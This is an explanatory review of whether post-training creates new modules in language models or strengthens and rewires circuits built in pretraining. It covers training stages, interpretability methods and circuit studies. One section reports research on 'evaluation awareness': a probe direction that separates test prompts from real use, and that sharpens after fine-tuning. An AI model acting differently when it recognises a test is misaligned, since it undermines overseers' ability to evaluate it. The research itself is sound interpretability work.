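# Whether post-training creates new modules in language models or reshapes what pretraining built

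## How language models are trained, and what would count as a module

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until it predicts a very large body of text well. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, reasons at length, declines some requests and keeps to a format.

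Researchers disagree about what post-training does inside the network. One view is that it builds new parts, such as separate ones for logic, mathematics, ethics or truthfulness. Another is that the parts already exist after pretraining, and post-training only changes when they become active and how they affect the answer. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mostly teaches a style of response, is a version of the second view. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new part, and defining that requires some terms for how models are trained and how they work internally.

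### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models with their data and intermediate versions, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. "Midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage taught the models to handle long documents. For the 32-billion model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, though the team later continued the final stage of post-training for another 21 days on fewer processors.

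The team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare for post-training. This complicates comparisons between base and post-trained models, because a base model trained this way has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text. A mechanism found in it did not necessarily come from predicting ordinary prose.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first in post-training. Developers train the model to reproduce example answers to prompts, token by token. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used 939,344 prompts for this stage, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made small reasoning models by fine-tuning existing models on roughly 800,000 samples curated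 with its large model R1, and that the results beat its own attempts to train small models by reinforcement learning. A distilled model can therefore reason at length without having been trained by reinforcement learning itself.

In preference training, people or a judging model compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described this method, applied after supervised fine-tuning. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Post-training of this sort adds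 no layers or units to the language model, so any "new module" has to consist of existing units with altered weights.

RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to that problem. The ideal trained model gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

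π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, r the reward, β the strength of the penalty and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the ideal result reweights answers that the reference model could already give. That sounds like a point for reuse, but the formula concerns outputs only. A network might need new internal machinery to carry out the reweighting. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues derive from this formula, needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It works on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, with larger adjustments where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly.

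In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward if it is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied this directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, and raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, rules scored them for correctness and format, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all 16 answers receive the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only if the model sometimes succeeds, which is why researchers often compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

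The stages can change a model's scores in different directions. Lambert and colleagues released the weights saved after each stage, here called stage checkpoints. For their 8-billion-parameter model, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 after SFT to 42.0 after DPO and 43.7 after RLVR, while the average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 and then 85.5. An experiment that compares only the base model with the finished assistant measures just the combined effect of these changes.

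Comparing checkpoints from different training stages can also mislead. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models were trained: "Think" models to reason at length, "Instruct" models to answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. The Instruct line started from the Think line's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint, so a change that appears in both may have happened only once, before they split.

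### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a transformer processes a prompt. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. If a prompt presents a statement and then asks whether it is true, information about the statement must reach that last position, either directly or through the question's positions.

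Two sorts of component do the work. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the MLP neurons. Each component adds its output to the state, so the state is a running sum of contributions. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, writes the sum as

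F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + α₂(x)v₂ + …

Here F₀ is a background part, each v is a fixed direction in the space of states, and each α is a number that depends on the input x. A direction is a line along which one property varies, for example from false to true. The readout is how the model turns states into an answer. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum, so a property with a small weight hardly affects the answer, however clearly the state contains it.

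A feature is an interpretable pattern in the states. Researchers usually find features with sparse dictionary methods, which break each state into a few patterns out of many thousands. Crosscoders do this for two models at once and are one tool for model diffing, which compares a base model's internals with those of its post-trained version.

A circuit is the set of heads and neurons, with their connections, that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example that is much tidier than real circuits. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by giving "Prize" a high score.

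### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal states to predict a property of the input. If it succeeds on examples outside its training set, the states contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. The success may even have little to do with the model, because the property may be easy to predict from the text alone. Laubrock, who used probes to distinguish human-written from AI-written texts, also ran classifiers on word and letter sequences for comparison, and another on the token embeddings, the network's input before any layer has processed it.

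Activation patching tests causes by replacing an internal state with one from another run. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves its states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some states with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those states carry the landmark's identity or information derived from it. Copying states from a run that produces a behaviour into one that doesn't shows which states are sufficient to restore it, and copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary. The two tests can give different results, because corrupting one component changes nothing if another can produce the behaviour alone, and restoring one changes nothing if the behaviour also needs another that is still corrupted.

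Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts both ask for a location, so patching misses the components that detect that kind of request. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) lists this dependence on prompt templates as one of the method's main shortcomings. A transplanted state may also be inconsistent with the other activations in the run that receives it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

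The variant useful for studying post-training is to run the *same* prompt through two checkpoints and copy states from one into the other. Laubrock does this and also joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, which is called stitching. Both methods are reasonable because the checkpoints descend from the same pretrained weights and their states remain largely comparable.

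Researchers ablate a component by setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on a different input, then record what the model can no longer do. Ablation can understate a component's importance, since other components may compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation can also overstate importance if the component never outputs zero in normal operation, because the unusual value itself then disrupts the rest of the network.

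Khemais proves that, in the additive model above, patching measures the *contrast* in a component's contribution between two runs, while ablation measures its *level* in one run. Suppose the background contributes 0.5 to a score whose sign decides the answer, and two components each add 1 on prompt A and subtract 1 on prompt B. The score on B is then -1.5. Copying either component from A raises the score on B to +0.5, which flips the answer, so a researcher who only patches would call each component decisive. Removing either component on B raises the score only to -0.5, so the answer doesn't change and a researcher who only ablates would call each one dispensable.

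In steering, researchers add a direction to the network's states and observe how its behaviour changes. This shows that the network responds to the direction, but not that it relies on that direction without the intervention. A large enough push in almost any direction will have some effect on behaviour. Laubrock therefore compared his truth and authorship directions with 100 control directions, half of them random and half taken from arbitrary splits of the texts, and checked how many of the shifted states stayed within the range that real texts produce.

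None of these methods is enough alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for combined evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### A test for a created module

A module, as the word is used here, is a set of components that one kind of task needs and that hardly matters for others. The claim "post-training created a module for X" then requires three things:

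1. The components matter for X. Disabling them in the post-trained model damages X.
2. Disabling them largely spares other tasks.
3. The base model lacks the function of these components, and has no equivalent elsewhere.

Many reported "modules" have never been tested against the requirement that disabling them spare other tasks. Researchers often find the neurons that are most active on mathematics and label them the mathematics module. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of a post-trained 3-billion-parameter model into groups and names each group from language-model summaries of the texts that activate it most. The researcher chooses the number of groups. With 10, one group covers algorithmic programming; with 20, it splits into several, including one for code analysis and debugging. Such a map helps researchers decide where to look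 for modules, but neurons can be active on a task without being needed for it.

Neuroscientists have long used a stricter standard called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) apply something close to it in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. For each of 46 tasks, they replaced the activity of the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect, then measured accuracy on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This is good evidence for modules, but an experiment on finished models alone can't show where they came from.

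The components of a module need not be whole neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of the tasks by ablation. In one type of network, removing neurons produced no double dissociation, with a separation index of 0.00. Removing directions that run across many neurons raised the index to 0.37, or 0.47 when the directions did not have to be at right angles. A search limited to neurons would have missed these modules. Such a search can also make post-training appear to have created a module when it only concentrated in a few neurons a function that the base model had spread over many.

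The requirement about the base model is hard to meet because it means showing that something is absent, and a base model can fail at X for incidental reasons, such as not recognising the chat format as a request for an answer. A fair search tries several kinds of prompt, includes worked examples, and looks for directions as well as neurons. If training only moved an existing function from one set of neurons to another, it did not create a new module.

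Post-training can produce the same improvement in behaviour without creating a module, in three ways. It can *strengthen a circuit*, so that the circuit contributes more wherever it is active. It can *switch a circuit on* in a context where it used to be inactive. For example, the base model might run a fact-checking circuit on encyclopedia text, and the assistant might run it in conversation too. Post-training can also *change the readout*, so that a signal of the same size has more effect on the answer.

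### One score, three routes

A small calculation makes the difference concrete. A user asks whether a true statement is true and adds a wrong hint. Let the model's answer score be

s = a·g·t + b·u + c·n,

with a positive score meaning the right answer. The truth signal is t = 1 and the user's hint is u = -1, with weight b = 1. The gate g sets how much of the truth signal gets through, and a is the weight the readout then gives it. The last term is a new feature n with weight c, absent from the base model. In each case below, the base model scores -0.5 and gives in to the hint, and the post-trained model scores +1.0 and does not.

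| Route | What training changes | Before | After | Post-trained model with base-model states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | a rises from 0.5 to 2, with g = 1 | 0.5 - 1 = -0.5 | 2 - 1 = +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Gate | g rises from 0.25 to 1, with a = 2 | 0.5 - 1 = -0.5 | 2 - 1 = +1.0 | +1.0 before the gate, -0.5 after it |
| New feature | n goes from 0 to 1, with a = 0.5, g = 1, c = 1.5 | 0.5 - 1 = -0.5 | 0.5 - 1 + 1.5 = +1.0 | -0.5 |

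The three behave identically. A probe for truth will not distinguish them either, because it can classify statements by the sign of the signal alone, and even the quarter-strength signal behind the half-closed gate changes sign between true and false statements.

The last column shows what happens when a researcher copies the base model's states into the post-trained model. In the readout case, both models have the same states, so the post-trained model still applies its weight of 2 to them and the score stays at +1.0. In the new-feature case, the copied state has n = 0, so the score falls back to -0.5. In the gate case, the result depends on the layer. A state copied from before the gate still passes through the post-trained model's open gate, so the score doesn't change. A state copied from after the gate carries only 0.25 of the truth signal, so the score is 2 × 0.25 - 1 = -0.5.

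Patching after an opened gate therefore gives the same result as patching a new feature. Trying other layers doesn't distinguish the two, because a new feature also first appears at some layer, and the post-trained model can still compute the new feature n from states copied from before that layer. Patching one direction at a time does distinguish them. If replacing only the truth signal lowers the score, the gate was responsible. If post-training instead added a new feature, that replacement doesn't change the score, which falls only when n is removed.

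Steering is limited evidence of whether post-training reused an existing feature or created a new one. Multiplying the truth signal by four in the base model raises the score to +1.0 in all three cases, including the one with the new feature. Repairing a base model by steering along an existing direction shows that reuse *could* have produced the change, but not that it did.

Ablation can show that a signal matters to the post-trained model even if training didn't change it. In the readout case, removing the truth signal lowers the score from +1.0 to -1.0, although patching showed that training had not changed the signal. Khemais's distinction between level and contrast applies here too.

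This simple model still leaves two ambiguities. First, a rise in g on a single prompt could mean that training has strengthened a circuit, in which case g rises on every prompt, or that training has switched the circuit on in a new context, in which case g rises only in conversations. Second, n may rise and fall with t on other prompts. In that case n is a second copy of a signal the base model already had, and training has not created a new module even though n itself is new.

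The assumption that the terms add up also fails in real networks. Disabling an attention head alters the input to the feed-forward block in the same layer, which changes that block's contribution. Khemais measured this side effect across 39 ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task. The larger the side effect, the worse the additive model predicted the ablated network's behaviour (a rank correlation of -0.83).

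## The case that post-training reuses what pretraining built

The idea that post-training mostly reuses existing machinery grew out of a finding that it can work with very little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model could also hold a coherent conversation, although the 1,000 examples included no dialogues.

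Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. The persona selection model is a related idea, in which post-training picks out one of the many characters a base model can already play.

### From little data to little change

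A small dataset could still change a network a great deal, so Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in the models' outputs in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a post-trained model answer questions by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. Over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or part of refusals and safety warnings. The two models also differed less later in the answer.

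This measure somewhat overstates what the base model can do on its own. At every position, the base model continues text that the post-trained model wrote, so it never has to produce an answer unaided. A single token can determine what follows, and a refusal and a helpful answer may differ from the first word. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having base models write whole answers themselves, prompted with a system message and as few as three example answers in an assistant's style. On their benchmark, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat their post-trained versions.

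*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that such experiments mostly tested chat style, which needs only cosmetic changes, and did not test reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that superficial changes account for much of what alignment achieves, especially in safety and avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

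C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program P may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis claims that, with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers built actual programs, each of which gives an upper bound on it. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of them. Reaching the best scores with only a pretrained model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores when they started from a post-trained model.

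This version of the hypothesis concedes a lot to the critics. A gigabyte can hold plenty of new machinery, and post-training evidently supplies much of what the long programs contained. Even a short program could add a new part, because its length limits the size of an addition but not its kind. In a network whose internal states hold 4,096 numbers, one direction takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so 151 kilobytes could specify about 18 new directions.

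### A wrapper over old abilities

If the hypothesis is right, the heads and neurons that perform a task in the base model should still perform it after post-training, with small changes. Abilities that seem lost should be easy to recover, and internal states copied from one checkpoint to the other should still work.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested some of this in small transformers whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment they pretrained a network to count how often the letter a, b or c occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. They made b occur exactly once more than a in the fine-tuning strings, so a network that could count a could take a shortcut and add one to that count.

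Networks that had rarely counted b in pretraining learned the shortcut. They did well only on strings where it worked, and they seemed to have lost the ability to count a. Yet after gentle fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged performance on the new task. A probe could still read the count of a from the network's internal states. Jain and colleagues call the added neurons a "wrapper", a small local change on top of an ability that remains intact.

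They also retrained the networks on the original task, reasoning that an ability that was still present should return quickly. Networks that had practised counting b thoroughly in pretraining could count a again within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison network, pretrained to count b and then trained to count a, needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. So the retrained networks learned clearly faster than the comparison network when fine-tuning had drawn on a relevant ability, but only fairly modestly faster when the ability had seemed to disappear.

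The team repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop writing plot twists. One of these models put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model reached 56% and the control 31%. After 3,000 steps the first model no longer led, with 75% to the control's 81%.

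The evidence that abilities stayed intact was weaker when fine-tuning used the larger of two learning rates, because the probe then recovered the count of "a" less well in networks that had learned the shortcut.

The wrapper is also a new part, though a tiny one. It nearly passes the test for a created module, because removing its neurons damages performance on the new task but not on the old one, and pretraining never required adding one to a count. Reuse and construction can happen together, as they did in this network, which kept its counter and gained a few neurons that adjust the result.

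### The same circuit in three fine-tuned models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies the question in an ordinary language model, Llama 7B. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven lettered boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them, a task known as entity tracking. Llama answered 66% correctly, while random guessing would give 14%. The researchers compared it with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna, trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy to 82%, although the task involves no calculation.

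The researchers found Llama's circuit by replacing the signal on one path between heads at a time with the signal from a scrambled prompt, then keeping the paths whose disruption hurt performance most. This left 72 heads in four groups. The first group reads the structure of the text around the box label. The second finds the correct object's position in the prompt, the third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to fetch the object's name.

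They then ran each fine-tuned model with only those 72 heads working normally and every other head set to its average output.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads only | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | arithmetic, small added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
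| FLoat | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. Goat and FLoat did better with the original circuit alone than the full base model did, so fine-tuning had improved the circuit. It also made the circuit larger. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and the additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

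To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations between two checkpoints run on the same prompt. They replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with those of the same heads in Goat, then measured Llama's accuracy over many prompts.

Patching the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Patching the heads that pass on its position gave a smaller but substantial gain. FLoat produced the same pattern.

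Llama can evidently use states from Goat, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had created a new way of encoding information. The experiment is weaker evidence about which components improved, because the fetching heads come late in the circuit and their outputs reflect earlier changes, including any in the MLPs. The 72-head test has a similar limitation. The researchers left every MLP layer in place, so a new function there would have counted as part of the old circuit.

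Prakash and colleagues warn that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models, and that showing whether the result is typical will require more of both. All three models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment did not test preference training or reinforcement learning.

### New components that copy old ones

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, followed a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, through much longer training. The circuit performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should continue with "Rebecca". Earlier researchers had mapped the circuit in detail and found that some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

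The researchers fine-tuned the model on this task for up to 100 passes through the data. The average difference between the scores of the right and wrong names was 3.55 in the original model, 6.32 after one pass and 26.83 after 100. New heads joined the circuit, but they performed the same functions as the old ones and added only 0.41 to the difference after 100 passes. Nearly all the improvement came from stronger effects of the original components. Some of the heads that joined were existing "backup" heads, which normally copy the name only if the main heads fail but began to copy it routinely. The MLP layers kept their roles, which partly addresses the gap in the entity-tracking study.

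In a second experiment, Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on wrong answers, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark", and after five passes the gap had fallen to -11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and some heads that had worked against the right name now worked against the repeated one. Training had kept the components but reversed what they did, so finding the same heads before and after post-training isn't enough to show that they still do the same thing. Retraining on correct examples restored the original mechanism.

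The team found similar strengthening, corruption and recovery in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick a year later than one in the prompt. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that, for prompts with misleading cues, post-training tunes a circuit built in pretraining.

### Changing the way a model writes

A network needs little reorganisation to learn a fine-tuning task that resembles pretraining. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied a much larger change, the conversion of ordinary language models into masked diffusion models. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Other developers had already converted two ordinary models by further training, turning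 Qwen2.5 7B into Dream and Llama 2 7B into DiffuLLaMA.

For each model and task, Kong and colleagues estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the answer and kept the top 1,000. They measured the overlap between the two lists as the fraction of all listed connections that appeared on both. They also computed the average layer at which the important computation took place. In two of the tasks, identifying an indirect object and predicting a later year, the earlier text largely determines the answer. The other two, Countdown and infilling, depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. In infilling, it must supply a missing passage that fits the text before and after it.

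| Task | Qwen to Dream: overlap | Average layer | Llama to DiffuLLaMA: overlap | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that about 324 of the 1,000 connections are on both lists, and an overlap of 0.008 means that about 16 are. Disabling the shared connections on the indirect-object task cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling an equal number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, the converted models relied on early layers instead, and disabling the early structures hurt accuracy more than disabling random or late ones.

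The two kinds of task differ more clearly in the depth of their computation than in the overlap. Dream shared more connections with Qwen on infilling than on indirect objects, even though its infilling computation moved ten layers earlier. The conversion changed the training objective, the data and the way of producing text at the same time, so the cause of the move is uncertain. Still, the result limits the reuse view, because inherited circuits were best preserved where they suited the new way of producing text, and elsewhere training reorganised much of the computation.

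### A representation that sharpens

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with the prompts in each pair differing only in whether the wording suggested an evaluation or a real user. They averaged the differences between the model's internal states across the pairs to get a direction. They then checked whether this direction separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, at four stages of training in the 7- and 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 models.

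The base models already separated the two to some degree. Performance rose markedly after SFT and then stayed about level through DPO and the final reasoning stage. The direction also changed mainly at SFT. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at least 0.998 between any two post-trained checkpoints. It was lower between the base model and the later checkpoints, at 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so these figures suggest that SFT rotated an existing direction rather than creating an unrelated one.

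The share of answers with any sign that the model recognised a test also rose after SFT, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger. Steering along the direction made these signs more common at every stage, including in the base models. The effect of steering grew with each stage of training in the smaller model, but was strongest in the base model for the larger one.

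This fits the idea that pretraining builds a representation and SFT sharpens it. The representation's origin is less certain, because the Olmo 3 base models had already seen assistant-like text in midtraining. The probe may also pick up differences in topic, style and length between the two sets of test prompts. Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to dominate the result, because they built the probe from matched pairs.

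### Tasks the base model could already do

The main objection to this evidence is that the researchers chose tasks on which reuse was likely. To compare circuits, they needed a working circuit in the base model. Llama already answered two-thirds of the box questions correctly, GPT-2 small already preferred the right name, and Jain and colleagues had deliberately pretrained their networks to count. Where a useful mechanism exists, strengthening it is an easy way for training to reduce errors, so these results are weak evidence of what happens on tasks for which the base model has none.

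Countdown comes closest to a test of this. Qwen solved 23.6% of the problems and Dream solved 47.7%, so the conversion brought a large gain. But Kong and colleagues compared circuits only on the 20.3% of problems that both models solved, which excluded the about 27% that only Dream solved. The restriction makes sense, since comparing a success with a failure would mix up the mechanism and the outcome, but it leaves out the cases that matter most to the objection.

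The comparison does pose another problem for the reuse view. Even on Countdown problems that Qwen could already solve, Dream relied on almost entirely different connections, so training doesn't necessarily keep a base model's method for a task it can already do.

The training method may also affect how much of the base model's circuit survives post-training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that, at peak performance on a new task, reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of that circuit than supervised fine-tuning did.

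The 2026 work thus extends the case for reuse to a new kind of representation and to a drastic change in training, but it doesn't answer the objection. Answering it requires tracing circuits on tasks that the base model fails and the post-trained model solves, then searching the base model for the same or equivalent components.

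## The case that post-training builds new machinery

The reuse view developed from experiments with very little post-training. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used only 1,000 examples in 2023. Developers now do far more post-training, which took weeks for the larger Olmo 3 model. With reinforcement learning, a model can also learn from answers it wrote itself, so its methods don't have to come from text written by people or a stronger model. Longer training of this kind gives new parts more opportunity to form.

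The amount of compute used in post-training is somewhat weaker evidence for new machinery than it appears, because reinforcement learning gives the network less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the network gets a correction for every token it predicts, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it gets one score for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

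A better argument for new machinery starts from tasks that the base model does badly, where it may have no working circuit to strengthen.

### Rewiring on tasks the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose tasks of this kind. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, a base model, on five types of arithmetic problem. They mostly used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Accuracy rose steeply, as these percentages show:

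| Task | Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

The team extracted a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, always in the same way. They paired each problem with a corrupted version, for example one with a minus sign in place of the plus. For every connection between two components, they then computed

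score = |(signal on corrupted input − signal on clean input) · average gradient|

The gradient, averaged over five steps between the two inputs, measures how sensitive the output is to that signal. The score estimates the effect of patching the connection, so there is no need to patch each one separately. The circuit consisted of the top 5% of connections.

On the team's measure, these circuits reproduced more than 70% of the full model's behaviour at every checkpoint, including before training, when most answers were wrong. A faithful circuit in a model that fails a task mainly describes how the model reaches its wrong answers, so it needn't be a weak version of a working mechanism.

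Wang and colleagues then counted the nodes (heads and MLP layers) and the edges (connections between them) that entered or left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next. As a share of the initial circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle, and the early layers stayed nearly the same. The same pattern appeared with full fine-tuning and in two larger models. The team concludes that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components.

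Part of the difference between edges and nodes comes from how one counts them. A head stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections remains, so many connections can change while the list of heads barely changes. The team didn't disable the added connections separately to see whether the new ability depended on them.

To test whether the changes were useful for training, the researchers added trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they added the same weights to five random layers. The changed connections therefore mark layers where further training helps more, but the experiment doesn't show what those connections compute.

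The hardest task combined two operations, as in (61 − 45) × 45. The base model solved 0.9% of these problems, and the fine-tuned versions solved about 60% to 67%. Wang and colleagues merged the circuits for addition/subtraction and multiplication/division and compared the result with the circuit for the combined task. The merged circuit and the combined-task circuit shared 470 of their top 1,000 connections, only somewhat more than the 357 shared by the two single-operation circuits. Some of the machinery for the combined task may come from simpler tasks, but more than half of the strongest connections differ.

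### Heads that appear in reasoning circuits

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the most direct claim that post-training creates specialised parts. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also trained their own versions, using either supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning or GRPO, a form of RLVR that scores each answer against others to the same question. They found circuits on AIME 2024 problems, using the same kind of scoring as Wang and colleagues.

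The starting model's circuit contained 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32 heads to it, supervised fine-tuning added 34, and reinforcement learning added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. About two-thirds of the original heads and all of the original MLP nodes remained in the circuit after distillation. But each MLP node represents a layer's entire feed-forward block, so the blocks could have changed greatly inside even though their nodes remained.

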